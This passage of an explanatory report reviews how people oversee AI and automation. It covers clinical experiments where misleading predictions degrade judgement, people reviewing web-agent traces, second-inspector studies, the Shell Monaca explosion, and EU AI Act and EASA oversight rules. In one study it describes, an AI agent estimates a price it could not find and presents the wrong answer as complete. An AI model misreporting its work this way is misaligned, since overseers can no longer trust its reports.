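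Participants did the last two trials without the aid. Those who had been reading its reasons got 50% right, against 39% for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is not good evidence that explanations preserve skill. If each trial is treated as independent, the results are consistent with anything from no benefit to a gain of about 23 percentage points. Participants also knew that the aid was about to be withdrawn, so the experiment tested whether they could do the task alone, not whether they would notice a failure.

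Wang and colleagues' driving experiment comes closest to testing the whole sequence because drivers had to take over after silent failures, but each driver experienced six, so the failures were not rare. The nuclear experiments tested experts, but at least some of the faults were announced. None of these studies combined experienced operators, a rare silent failure and manual recovery, the situation the Royal Majesty's officers faced.

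Recruiting experts would not be enough if the task stayed the same. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship's navigators but asked them to interpret what an automatic collision-avoidance system was showing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites several expert studies that generally favour transparency, including nautical work by van de Merwe's group. It also notes that experts at work often supervise automation and intervene, rather than respond to isolated pieces of advice.

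A test of recovery would also have to count unnecessary interventions. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes remote operators of automated vehicles who normally received a visual alert ten seconds after a vehicle had stopped. When the researchers sometimes removed the alert, operators intervened more often, although the researchers had expected them to miss necessary interventions. Operators had apparently taken the alert as a sign that they could leave the vehicle alone, which prevents unnecessary interventions as long as the alert is right.

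## The Ohio State nursing experiment: explanations beside a wrong prediction

Hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate usually just displays a risk, and a nurse decides how worried to be. A wrong prediction should therefore do little harm if the nurse can tell that it is wrong. To help nurses spot errors, designers may add an explanation, such as marks on the vital signs that matter most. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested predictions with and without such marks on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. When a prediction was badly wrong, participants were much worse at judging patients than they were with no AI, and the explanation hardly helped.

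### Ten patients, four displays

The participants, mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, acted as nurses monitoring patients remotely. Each assessed ten cases from the records of past intensive-care patients and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Performance was better if concern was high for emergency patients and low for the others. Every display included the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) lists four versions:

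- no AI help;
- a predicted chance, as a percentage, that the patient would soon need emergency care, shown as a solid red bar;
- annotations highlighting data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

The researchers' 2025 article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone had weaker effects than predictions, helping somewhat when the algorithm was right and harming somewhat when it was wrong.

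The algorithm and the nurses had different strengths, so they should have worked well together. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants without AI found easy. But when participants saw a misleading prediction for those cases, they got them wrong too, losing their advantage where the algorithm most needed correcting.

### How performance can fall by more than 100%

A fall of more than 100% does not mean that participants got more than all of the cases wrong. The researchers expressed each change in concern as a share of how well participants separated emergencies from non-emergencies without AI:

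change in performance = shift in concern towards the right answer ÷ unaided gap in concern

Suppose that without AI, participants give emergency patients an average of 7 and other patients an average of 3, a gap of 4 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 2.2, the shift is 4.8 points in the wrong direction, and

−4.8 ÷ 4 = −1.2

or 120% worse. At 100% worse, the emergency patient would get a 3, the same as a typical non-emergency patient without AI. Beyond 100%, the patient who is about to need urgent care causes less concern than one who is not.

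### A misleading prediction on a night shift

The researchers illustrate the danger with an imagined case. A nurse is working the night shift on an understaffed surgical ward, where alarms have sounded all night, mostly for nothing. A dashboard rates each patient's vital signs and labels one patient "low risk", so the nurse moves on to others. Minutes later an alarm sounds because that patient's oxygen has dropped dangerously low. The nurse stabilises the patient, then sees that the algorithm had missed a slow rise in heart rate over several hours.

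The evidence was available for hours, but the label gave the nurse a reason not to look at it. The oxygen alarm was the backup that worked. It used a different measurement and did not depend on the prediction, but it sounded only once the patient was in danger.

The experiment had no later alarm to correct a rating. With only this patient's chart, a participant might notice the rising heart rate and choose a 7. With a low prediction beside the chart, the same heart rate is easier to attribute to something harmless, such as pain after the operation, and the rating might drop to 2 or 3. An annotation could draw attention to the heart rate without making clear that the prediction had overlooked it. When the two conflicted in the experiment, participants usually followed the prediction bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away".

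### Why the annotations made so little difference

Participants can read the bar at a glance, but the annotations take longer. Those who look at the bar first already have an answer in mind when they reach the evidence, and may read the evidence as support for it. The researchers' follow-up analyses fit this account. Participants could not reliably recognise when predictions were right or wrong, and the researchers concluded that the AI had changed how participants thought about the patients, not that they had stopped trying. However, ratings are fairly weak evidence of how people think. A more direct test would show some participants the annotations, and add the bar only after they had studied the chart.

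The annotations also described the patient rather than the model. A few marked readings don't show that the algorithm performs badly on a particular kind of patient. The first design principle on a preliminary list from Rayo's laboratory is that a machine should show people how it fails to match the world, even when it has not detected the mismatch itself. A display can partly do this. If the dashboard listed the readings behind its prediction, the nurse could see that it had used only the latest heart rate and not the trend, even though the software had registered no fault.

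An explanation can also miss what the prediction missed. An algorithm that has overlooked a slow rise in heart rate may not mark it as relevant, and will then direct the nurse's attention elsewhere. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that made the Royal Majesty's position check ineffective, and it may be why annotations alone also did some harm.

Finally, checking takes time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. To check a risk prediction, a nurse has to read much the same chart as a nurse working without AI, so the prediction saves little time. Checking 20 patients at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, and the dashboard was supposed to reduce this work. Time pressure probably explains less of the experiment's result, since participants had only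 ten cases and the researchers do not blame a lack of effort.

### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% in the least experienced group and from 82% to 46% in the most experienced group.

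That experiment measured the effect of wrong suggestions but did not test whether explanations prevent the harm. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations by giving clinicians written cases with systematically biased predictions. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that the predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that standard explanations did not prevent the decline. It also cites a 2026 study in which training people about AI did not eliminate automation bias.

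Recent medical assistants built on large language models (AI systems that generate text) explain their answers differently, by linking to sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested one, CORA, with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The effect of the citations depended on whose initial answer was right.

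| Starting point and good outcome | Doctor judged that a citation supported CORA | Doctor found no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopts the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor keeps the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors had good reason to give weight to the citations, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But when a signal is usually reliable, the remaining errors are more convincing. The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so doctors already persuaded by CORA's answer may have been more willing to see support in the source.

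The doctors seem to have used the explanation better than the nursing participants did, because they nearly always kept a right answer when they found no support for CORA's wrong one. They had committed to an answer beforehand, and the study required them to judge every source. Few doctors would do that for each question on a busy day. Committing first also did not save the 15 who gave up a right answer when a source appeared to support the wrong one. (Strictly, these are 15 decisions, and some may have come from the same doctor.)

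### When the form or order of advice helped

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found that doctors could improve on poor advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly by adjusting fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers gave 228 US critical-care doctors up to six difficult written cases each. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. Each doctor handled one case without AI and saw one of three kinds of advice on the others.

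| Advice | Doctors chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, although the researchers had thought that leaving doctors more choice would protect them from bad advice. When the single recommendation was poor, doctors who saw it often chose a slightly different treatment, such as the same drugs with a little more fluid, and these adjusted plans were frequently better. Some doctors wrote that the advice had made them reconsider the case, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me".

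The gain over unaided doctors, from 47.1% to 56.3%, was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the advice helped. Doctors also moved towards the exact treatment recommended about as much when it was poor as when it was good. They may have coped better than the nursing participants because they were specialists, or because a treatment plan is easier to adjust than a judgement about whether a patient is in danger.

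Changing when people see advice has had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. But in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who consulted it second. Their overall scores, 85% and 82%, did not differ significantly. The trial did not test a faulty model. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made clinicians rely on it more was likely to help.

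Doctors sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists checked the first reading of each scan. Their odds of overturning a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from an AI as when it came from a person. Checking another reader's work may have made them more critical than the nursing participants, who were assessing a patient with the software's help.

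*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, describes a study in which clinicians given explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also lists it among three studies in which greater reliance on AI sometimes came with over-reliance or related biases, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short. As in several of the transparency experiments, the better overall score may have come from accepting more correct advice rather than catching more errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly reports that richer advice and explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions from 61.8% to 66.9% but did not make participants better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

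### Reviewing the work of an AI agent

The same problem occurs outside hospitals, when people check an AI agent's finished work. Many agents provide a trace, a record of their steps and the reasons for them. This explanation can run to dozens of screenshots and paragraphs, and there may be one wrong assumption somewhere in it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of an agent that browses the web, each with 12 technology workers. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct saving.

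The second study compared shorter summaries of the trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still copy the wrong price.

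In the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 on the ordinary display. Accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a 7-point scale. The sample was small, so the speed gain could be due to chance, and the evidence for higher confidence is only slightly stronger. Many participants redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference in accuracy between the displays.

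The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the trace recorded as complete. If the agent had not completed the requirement, the tick made its mistake more convincing. A better aid would let the person test the answer against the source. *HANSEL* (Zhang, 2026) presents such an aid for web agents. Someone who sees that the agent searched the wrong location can correct the location on the evidence page and get new results. In a study of 14 people, the aid reduced the time and effort of checking.

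### Testing people and AI together

The Ohio State researchers conclude that nobody should judge a safety-critical AI system by its own accuracy. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), they say that tests should at least measure people and AI together and include cases that span the full range of AI performance. They have been developing their method, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. Morey and Rayo explain in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that it tracks how the joint performance of people and machine changes as cases become more challenging, in order to anticipate situations that the test did not include.

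They want separate results for good, mediocre and poor outputs because an average can conceal the worst ones. Suppose that accurate predictions improve performance by 60%, that misleading ones degrade it by 110%, and that 1 prediction in 20 is misleading. The average change is

0.95 × 60% − 0.05 × 110% = 51.5%

which looks like an excellent product. Yet for one patient in 20, the nurses would do worse than if they had given an emergency patient the rating of a non-emergency patient. On these figures, the average stays positive until more than a third of predictions are misleading.

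Sivaraman and colleagues' work gives a good independent reason to test this way. On the records of 6,928 past patients, their model's recommendations appeared better overall than the original doctors' decisions, but not in most kinds of complex case. The doctors in their experiment did much better than the poor recommendations they received, though the nursing experiment might have led one to expect the opposite. One could not have predicted either result from the model's average accuracy.

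The researchers acknowledge that joint testing takes expertise and planning and is slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone. Most of their projects have had 20 to 30 participants, and they could recruit 462 for this one partly because it was tied to a course. They also describe testing AI with people as the only reliable way at present to predict its effects in practice, which is a strong claim from people with a stake in the method. *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page from Ohio State University's technology licensing office, lists Morey and Rayo as the method's creators.

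The experiment does not show how far its results apply on a real ward. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how nurses in general would respond, although the analysis took clinical experience into account. A separate pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, suggests that working nurses might be misled too. Its mostly nursing group accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, despite trusting them less on average than the correct ones. On a ward, though, a nurse can also examine the patient, ask a colleague or check again in ten minutes.

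Ten cases can show that a misleading prediction is dangerous, but estimating how often a hospital will get one requires data on the algorithm's errors among that hospital's own patients. The researchers also warn that fixing the failures a test reveals does not make a system safe, because the fix can introduce new failures. A hospital that updates its model would therefore need to test it with nurses again, and the cost makes it tempting to test only the software.

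## A person and a robot inspecting the same work: when a second check adds little

Factories and hospitals use people as a second check, to catch faults that a machine or a colleague missed on the first inspection. A second check is appealing for the same reason as redundant sensors, but it gives the expected protection only if the second inspector searches as well as they would alone and the faults left over from the first check are no harder to spot than the rest.

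### Circuit boards and a robot arm

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people inspect less well after a robot has already checked the same work. They had 42 students in Berlin search 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other believed that a robot arm called Panda had inspected each board first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot only moved as if it were inspecting, and the researchers had set the marks in advance.

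Participants used the mouse to move a small clear square over each blurred picture, so the software could record how much of each board they looked at and for how long. The red marks covered every defect in the first three blocks of 80 pictures but left out five of the 24 defects in the last block.

People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average and missed 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3 and missed 34%. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and were spending about 11 seconds on a picture by the end. They also rated their own effort, performance and sense of responsibility similarly high.

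The researchers suggest that people in the robot group kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite an earlier experiment in which people opened the information that would have exposed a machine's error, missed the error, and afterwards did not know what they had looked at. The Royal Majesty's officers did something similar when they copied coordinates from a screen that also showed the warning letters.

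Nobody measured attention in the circuit-board study, though, and the result has another possible explanation. People are worse at finding targets that rarely appear, which Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calls the low-prevalence effect. The students working alone came across a defect on about one board in four, while those working after the robot went through 240 boards without finding a defect it had missed. This difference could have lowered the second group's score even if they were trying just as hard.

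The result is also statistically fragile because it appears to be significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes that any difference will be in the predicted direction. On a two-sided test, the reported statistic gives a p-value of about 0.07, just above the usual threshold.

The second check was still useful. The scripted robot missed 5 of 96 defects, or about 5%. A person who finds two-thirds of those reduces the pair's misses to about 2%, whereas people working alone missed about 20% of all defects. If people had caught the robot's misses at the same rate as they caught defects when working alone, the pair would have missed less than 1%.

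### Two people watching one machine

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek had participants monitor and cross-check an automated process while doing other tasks. Some did the monitoring alone and others shared this task with a partner. Some pairs knew that only the team's result would count, while others expected individual feedback afterwards.

Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than those working alone, and found 25% fewer automation failures. Even when combined, a pair's score was no better than one person's. The same effect could have limited the value of the second operator Uber removed from its test cars.

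Reduced effort would not normally wipe out the whole benefit of a partner. Suppose that a person alone catches 60% of failures and each partner in a pair catches 45%. If the partners' misses were independent, the pair would catch

1 − 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.70

or 70%. So the partners may also have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage.

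When participants expected individual feedback, they checked about as much as people working alone, and the pairs then did better than one person. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey also used a simulated chemical plant, with 36 participants, to compare checking alone with checking in pairs. Cymek later reported that people in such studies checked less when they had a partner.

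Her own two experiments from 2024 had a more encouraging result. About 60 people in each searched for the letter E in visual noise made to resemble a mammogram. Only one picture in ten contained an E. In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's marks. In the second, the marks were visible until the last block, though they were again scripted.

| Measure | Alone | First of two | Second of two | Pair combined |
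|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 9, marks hidden | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Targets found out of 9, marks visible until the last block | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Seconds per picture, second experiment | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| False alarms per 320 pictures, second experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors who saw marks spent significantly less time on each picture than first inspectors, but they did not do significantly worse on any measure of effort or detection than people working alone. Pairs clearly found more targets than one person.

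These experiments don't overturn the 2018 result, because participants had only one task instead of several. The combined score in the second experiment is also somewhat artificial, because Cymek added together the targets found by first and second inspectors who had never exchanged results. In the last block, a real second inspector would have seen about four genuine marks, and might have searched the rest of the pictures less carefully.

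### Loafing and compensation

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Social compensation means working harder to make up for a weak partner. Both make sense if people adjust their effort to how much difference they expect it to make.

According to research reviewed by Cymek and colleagues, people are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell who contributed what, their partner is good at the task, both do the same work, or the task seems unimportant. In one document-checking experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

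People seem to be influenced more by what they see of a partner's work than by the partner's reputation. In one study, second inspectors checked ultrasonic images of a copper component after a partner who had found only 66% of the flaws. Researchers told some of them that the partner was highly experienced. These inspectors detected as many flaws as those who had heard nothing about the partner's experience, presumably because both groups could see what the partner had missed.

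Workload may also matter. When Cymek and a colleague gave people three tasks at once, second inspectors cut their checking substantially if they could see a reliable partner's ratings, but not if the ratings were hidden. The drop was much smaller in her single-task experiments, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

People are therefore most likely to loaf when their partner is a machine that is nearly always right. They may check a mediocre one more closely, as when Gegoff and colleagues' participants rejected more of the wrong plans from an unreliable adviser. But it is unclear whether people loaf with machines for the same reasons as with colleagues. In an earlier experiment, people worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. Their output did not differ, though those paired with the robot tended to report less effort.

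### Does an 80% human with a 60% AI miss only 8%?

LabSafety Bench tests whether AI models can recognise hazards in a laboratory. Its creators concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy there because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects that this judges the AI as if it worked alone, when an imperfect AI could still catch hazards that a tired or distracted person overlooks. One of the paper's examples pairs a person who catches 80% of hazards with an AI that catches 60%. Together they miss

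0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

or 8%. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the person is as good at catching the hazards that the AI misses as at catching any others. Without that assumption, the calculation is

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI has missed)

If the person misses half of the 40% that the AI misses, the pair misses 20% (0.4 × 0.5), the same as the person would have missed alone.

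| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Hazards the pair misses |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 8% |
| 35% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 24% |

Some hazards are hard for both the person and the AI to detect, and this alone can raise the team's miss rate to 20%, the same as the person's rate when working alone. At that point, the AI misses every hazard the person misses. The team's rate can rise above 20% only if working with the AI makes the person search less carefully or dismiss correct warnings.

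In the circuit-board experiment, the share of the robot's misses that people also missed rose from 15% to 34%. If the 20% in this example rose in the same proportion, to 44%, the pair would miss about 18% of hazards, and the AI would add very little. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people are unlikely to trust an AI that misses 40% of hazards as much as a robot that has been right for 240 boards.

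The 8% figure also assumes that the person acts on every correct warning. The AI catches 60% of hazards, and the person would have missed a fifth of those, or 12% of the total. If the person dismisses a quarter of the warnings about that 12% as false alarms, another 3% of hazards get through and the pair misses 11%. Radpour treats false alarms mainly as an inconvenience, but people learn to ignore a tool that raises many of them.

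The paper makes the benefit of a second check conditional on weakly correlated errors, describes correlated errors as the most dangerous case, and calls for benchmarks to measure them. But it claims that an advisory AI's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, without measuring this for the pairs in its example. In the nursing experiment, misleading predictions led people to misjudge patients they could assess well on their own.

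Radpour has better support for the broader argument that an imperfect AI can be worth having. In a clinical study that the paper cites, AI assistance reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That result comes from people and AI working together, whereas the 8% figure has no such evidence behind it.

### Eleven safeguards at Shell Monaca

An explosion at Shell's plastics plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, on 4 June 2025 shows that many checks can add little when they all depend on people. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) released its final report on the explosion in September 2026.

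The plant has seven furnaces that turn ethane into ethylene, a flammable gas. Workers had isolated Furnace 5 for cleaning by closing two motor-operated valves in series on the pipe to a quench tower. Either valve alone could keep gas from flowing back into the furnace. While returning the furnace to service, an engineer who had never done the task opened both. Gas from the tower reached pilot flames and exploded about six minutes later. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, nobody was killed or seriously injured, and Shell estimated the property damage at $95 million.

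Shell had already recognised that backflow could cause a fatal explosion. gHale (2026) reports in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* that the CSB found the company relied on 11 controls to prevent it, all administrative, meaning they worked only if managers and workers knew and followed the rules.

If 11 independent controls each failed one time in ten, all 11 would fail together once in 100 billion times. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the CSB report, Shell had carried out essentially the same operation successfully 19 times before the explosion. One failure in 20 attempts is too little data to establish a rate. But even if the true rate were one in 1,000, each of 11 independent controls would have to fail more than half the time. The controls are much more likely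 to have shared weaknesses.

One weakness was the screen, which showed three nearly identical valves whose tags differed only in the last digit, without clear labels or a confirmation step. Bureaucracy Times reports that the tags ended in 511, 512 and 513, and that the screen jumped back to the top after the engineer entered a debug mode and the engineer then opened the wrong valve. An alarm sounded, but its text was almost identical to that for the intended valve. The operators were expecting a valve to open, so they acknowledged the alarm and did nothing more. The intended valve later opened too.

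The alarm alerted the operators to a moving valve but did not help them find the mistake. They would have learned much more from a message that the tower was about to be open to a furnace with lit pilots than from a tag number. Such a message might also have helped the engineer, who had limited knowledge of the process.

Selas Linde North America, which licensed the furnace technology to Shell, had supplied engineered controls against backflow that worked through a local control panel. Shell had not set up the panel for reopening the two isolation valves. Bureaucracy Times reports that Shell's hazard team had judged further engineering controls "grossly disproportional to the risk reduction". Among the safeguards in its earlier analysis were a methane alarm and a start-up procedure, but on the day of the explosion the alarm was suppressed and nobody was using the procedure.

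### What makes a second check worth having

A second check needs information that can reveal the first one's mistake. At Monaca, the engineer and the operators all relied on nearly identical tags, so the same confusion could mislead them all. Measuring the gas in the furnace would not have required anyone to read a tag correctly. The evidence for this requirement comes mainly from accidents, including Air France 447, in which ice blocked the speed sensors at the same time. The inspection experiments do not test it, because everyone looked at the same pictures. A person and an AI may notice different things in a photograph, but neither can find a crack that isn't visible in it.

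It also helps if the second inspector reaches a judgement before seeing the first one's answer. In Cymek's experiment with hidden marks, first inspectors missed about 50% of the targets and second inspectors about 54%. If their misses were independent, pairs would miss about 27%. The pairs missed 29%, so the misses were nearly independent when two people looked at the same picture separately.

However, hiding the marks did not clearly improve team performance. In the last block, pairs found 70% of targets with hidden marks and 67% in the experiment with visible ones. Second inspectors who saw marks also raised the fewest false alarms. Similarly, one mammography study found that detection improved marginally when the second radiologist did not see the first one's diagnosis, but false alarms also rose slightly.

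People inspecting the circuit boards could search first, then see the robot's marks and look again wherever the marks differed from their own findings. This might add little time, because people spent as long on each board with marks as without them. The researchers in that study did not test this arrangement.

The best evidence that individual accountability helps is the 2018 experiment, in which merely expecting personal feedback restored the advantage of working in pairs. In the 2024 experiment with visible marks, first inspectors knew that someone would see their work, and they spent longer on each picture than people working alone, though the difference fell just short of significance. But accountability also requires someone to check the work. Uber threatened to fire operators for using a phone but rarely looked at the recordings.

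Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, which is difficult when the check is meant to find unknown faults. Airports get around this by inserting images of fake threats into baggage scans. A factory could likewise mix in boards with known defects that the robot leaves unmarked. This would show how well each person checks the robot and make unmarked defects less rare.

When engineers can define the dangerous state in advance, an engineered barrier can prevent it without anyone having to notice it. According to Bureaucracy Times, Shell added logic after the explosion that keeps the tower-side valve closed if someone has opened the furnace-side valve by mistake. Operations staff can now move the valves from the local panel, so a process control engineer no longer has to override the safety system. In WPXI's *Federal investigators release final report on explosion, fire at Shell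 Polymers Monaca* (2026), CSB investigator Owen Trippany recommends engineered safeguards for serious hazards "rather than relying solely on procedures and worker actions".

Although the case for this barrier rests on one accident, it is strong because the logic blocks the combination of open valves that caused the explosion. Writing such a rule for every possible defect on a circuit board would be much harder. An automatic barrier can also act on false information, as MCAS did. And it protects only in the situations it has been set up for, so in *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) the CSB recommends that Shell maintain a control against backflow in "all modes of furnace operation".

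## European rules: what the AI Act and the aviation regulator ask of human oversight

AI systems can fail in ways that no engineered barrier like Shell's is designed for, and European law relies partly on people to catch those failures. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement, and AI safety components in some regulated products. Article 14 lists what the people overseeing such a system must be able to do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning the same requirements into aviation rules.

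### Article 14, clause by clause

According to the text in humanoversaight's *Article 14*, high-risk systems must be designed with suitable interface tools and must allow people to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The article then lists five abilities that overseers must have "as appropriate and proportionate".

Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions. They can learn about the limitations before they start work, but Boeing's pilots could not because the manual left out MCAS. Monitoring depends on the live display, and the tablet in Uber's test car did not show that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.

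Clause (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five clauses, because knowing about the bias does not remove it. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual, without showing that the warning makes anyone rely on the system less.

Clause (c) covers interpreting the output correctly, which helps more when the output is ambiguous than when it is clear but wrong. In the Ohio State researchers' imagined case, the nurse understood the label "low risk", but the label was mistaken.

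Clause (d) lets overseers decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. How useful this is depends on the time available. A recruiter can take a day to reverse an AI system's rejection of a candidate, but even an attentive operator in Tempe would have had only a few seconds to intervene.

Clause (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene or to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company's draft guide to complying with the article, lists a kill switch first among its measures. A kill switch would suit a robot arm, but an aircraft in flight has no safe halted state, so stopping its automation is safe only if someone is ready to fly it.

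### Who must do what, and when

The AI Act divides human oversight between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. According to the website SAIG, Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent, trained and authorised people to oversee the system.

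This division can leave a gap in training. A provider may rely on training that it does not give, and a deployer may train its staff without knowing what the provider assumed they would do. The Air France 447 accident exposed such a gap in how crews were trained for unreliable airspeed.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The amending law that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

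- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in recruitment or border control;
- 2 August 2028 for AI embedded as a safety component in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support would be ready.

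The requirements apply less directly to aviation. Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14. Makers of cockpit systems will therefore deal mainly with EASA's version of those requirements.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA (2026) outlined its approach in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. EASA classifies AI by how the system and its user share the work. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes the classification's sub-levels in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

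| Level | What the AI does | Sub-levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide | 1A: general assistance; 1B: help with decisions |
| 2: human-AI teaming | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration |
| 3: advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A: people can override it; 3B: they cannot |

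The scheme also has a Level 0, for AI that processes information without any link to a decision. The assistant that highlighted possible conflicts for the Australian students would be Level 1, and the one that resolved conflicts itself would be Level 2.

FOR-DEC AI, a candidate for Level 1, is a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says in AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

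The levels describe formal authority, which can differ from actual influence. Participants in the nursing experiment made every judgement themselves, as they would with a Level 1 system, but misleading predictions still made their judgements much worse. A regulator that relaxed its requirements because a person formally makes the decision would underestimate this risk.

Mitchell says EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any Level 3B system before 2050. If he is right, most of the aviation AI that people oversee in the next few years will give advice.

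### What the 2025 proposal covers

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and gives guidance on human factors, ethics and AI assurance, which is the evidence that a system works reliably under the conditions it was designed for.

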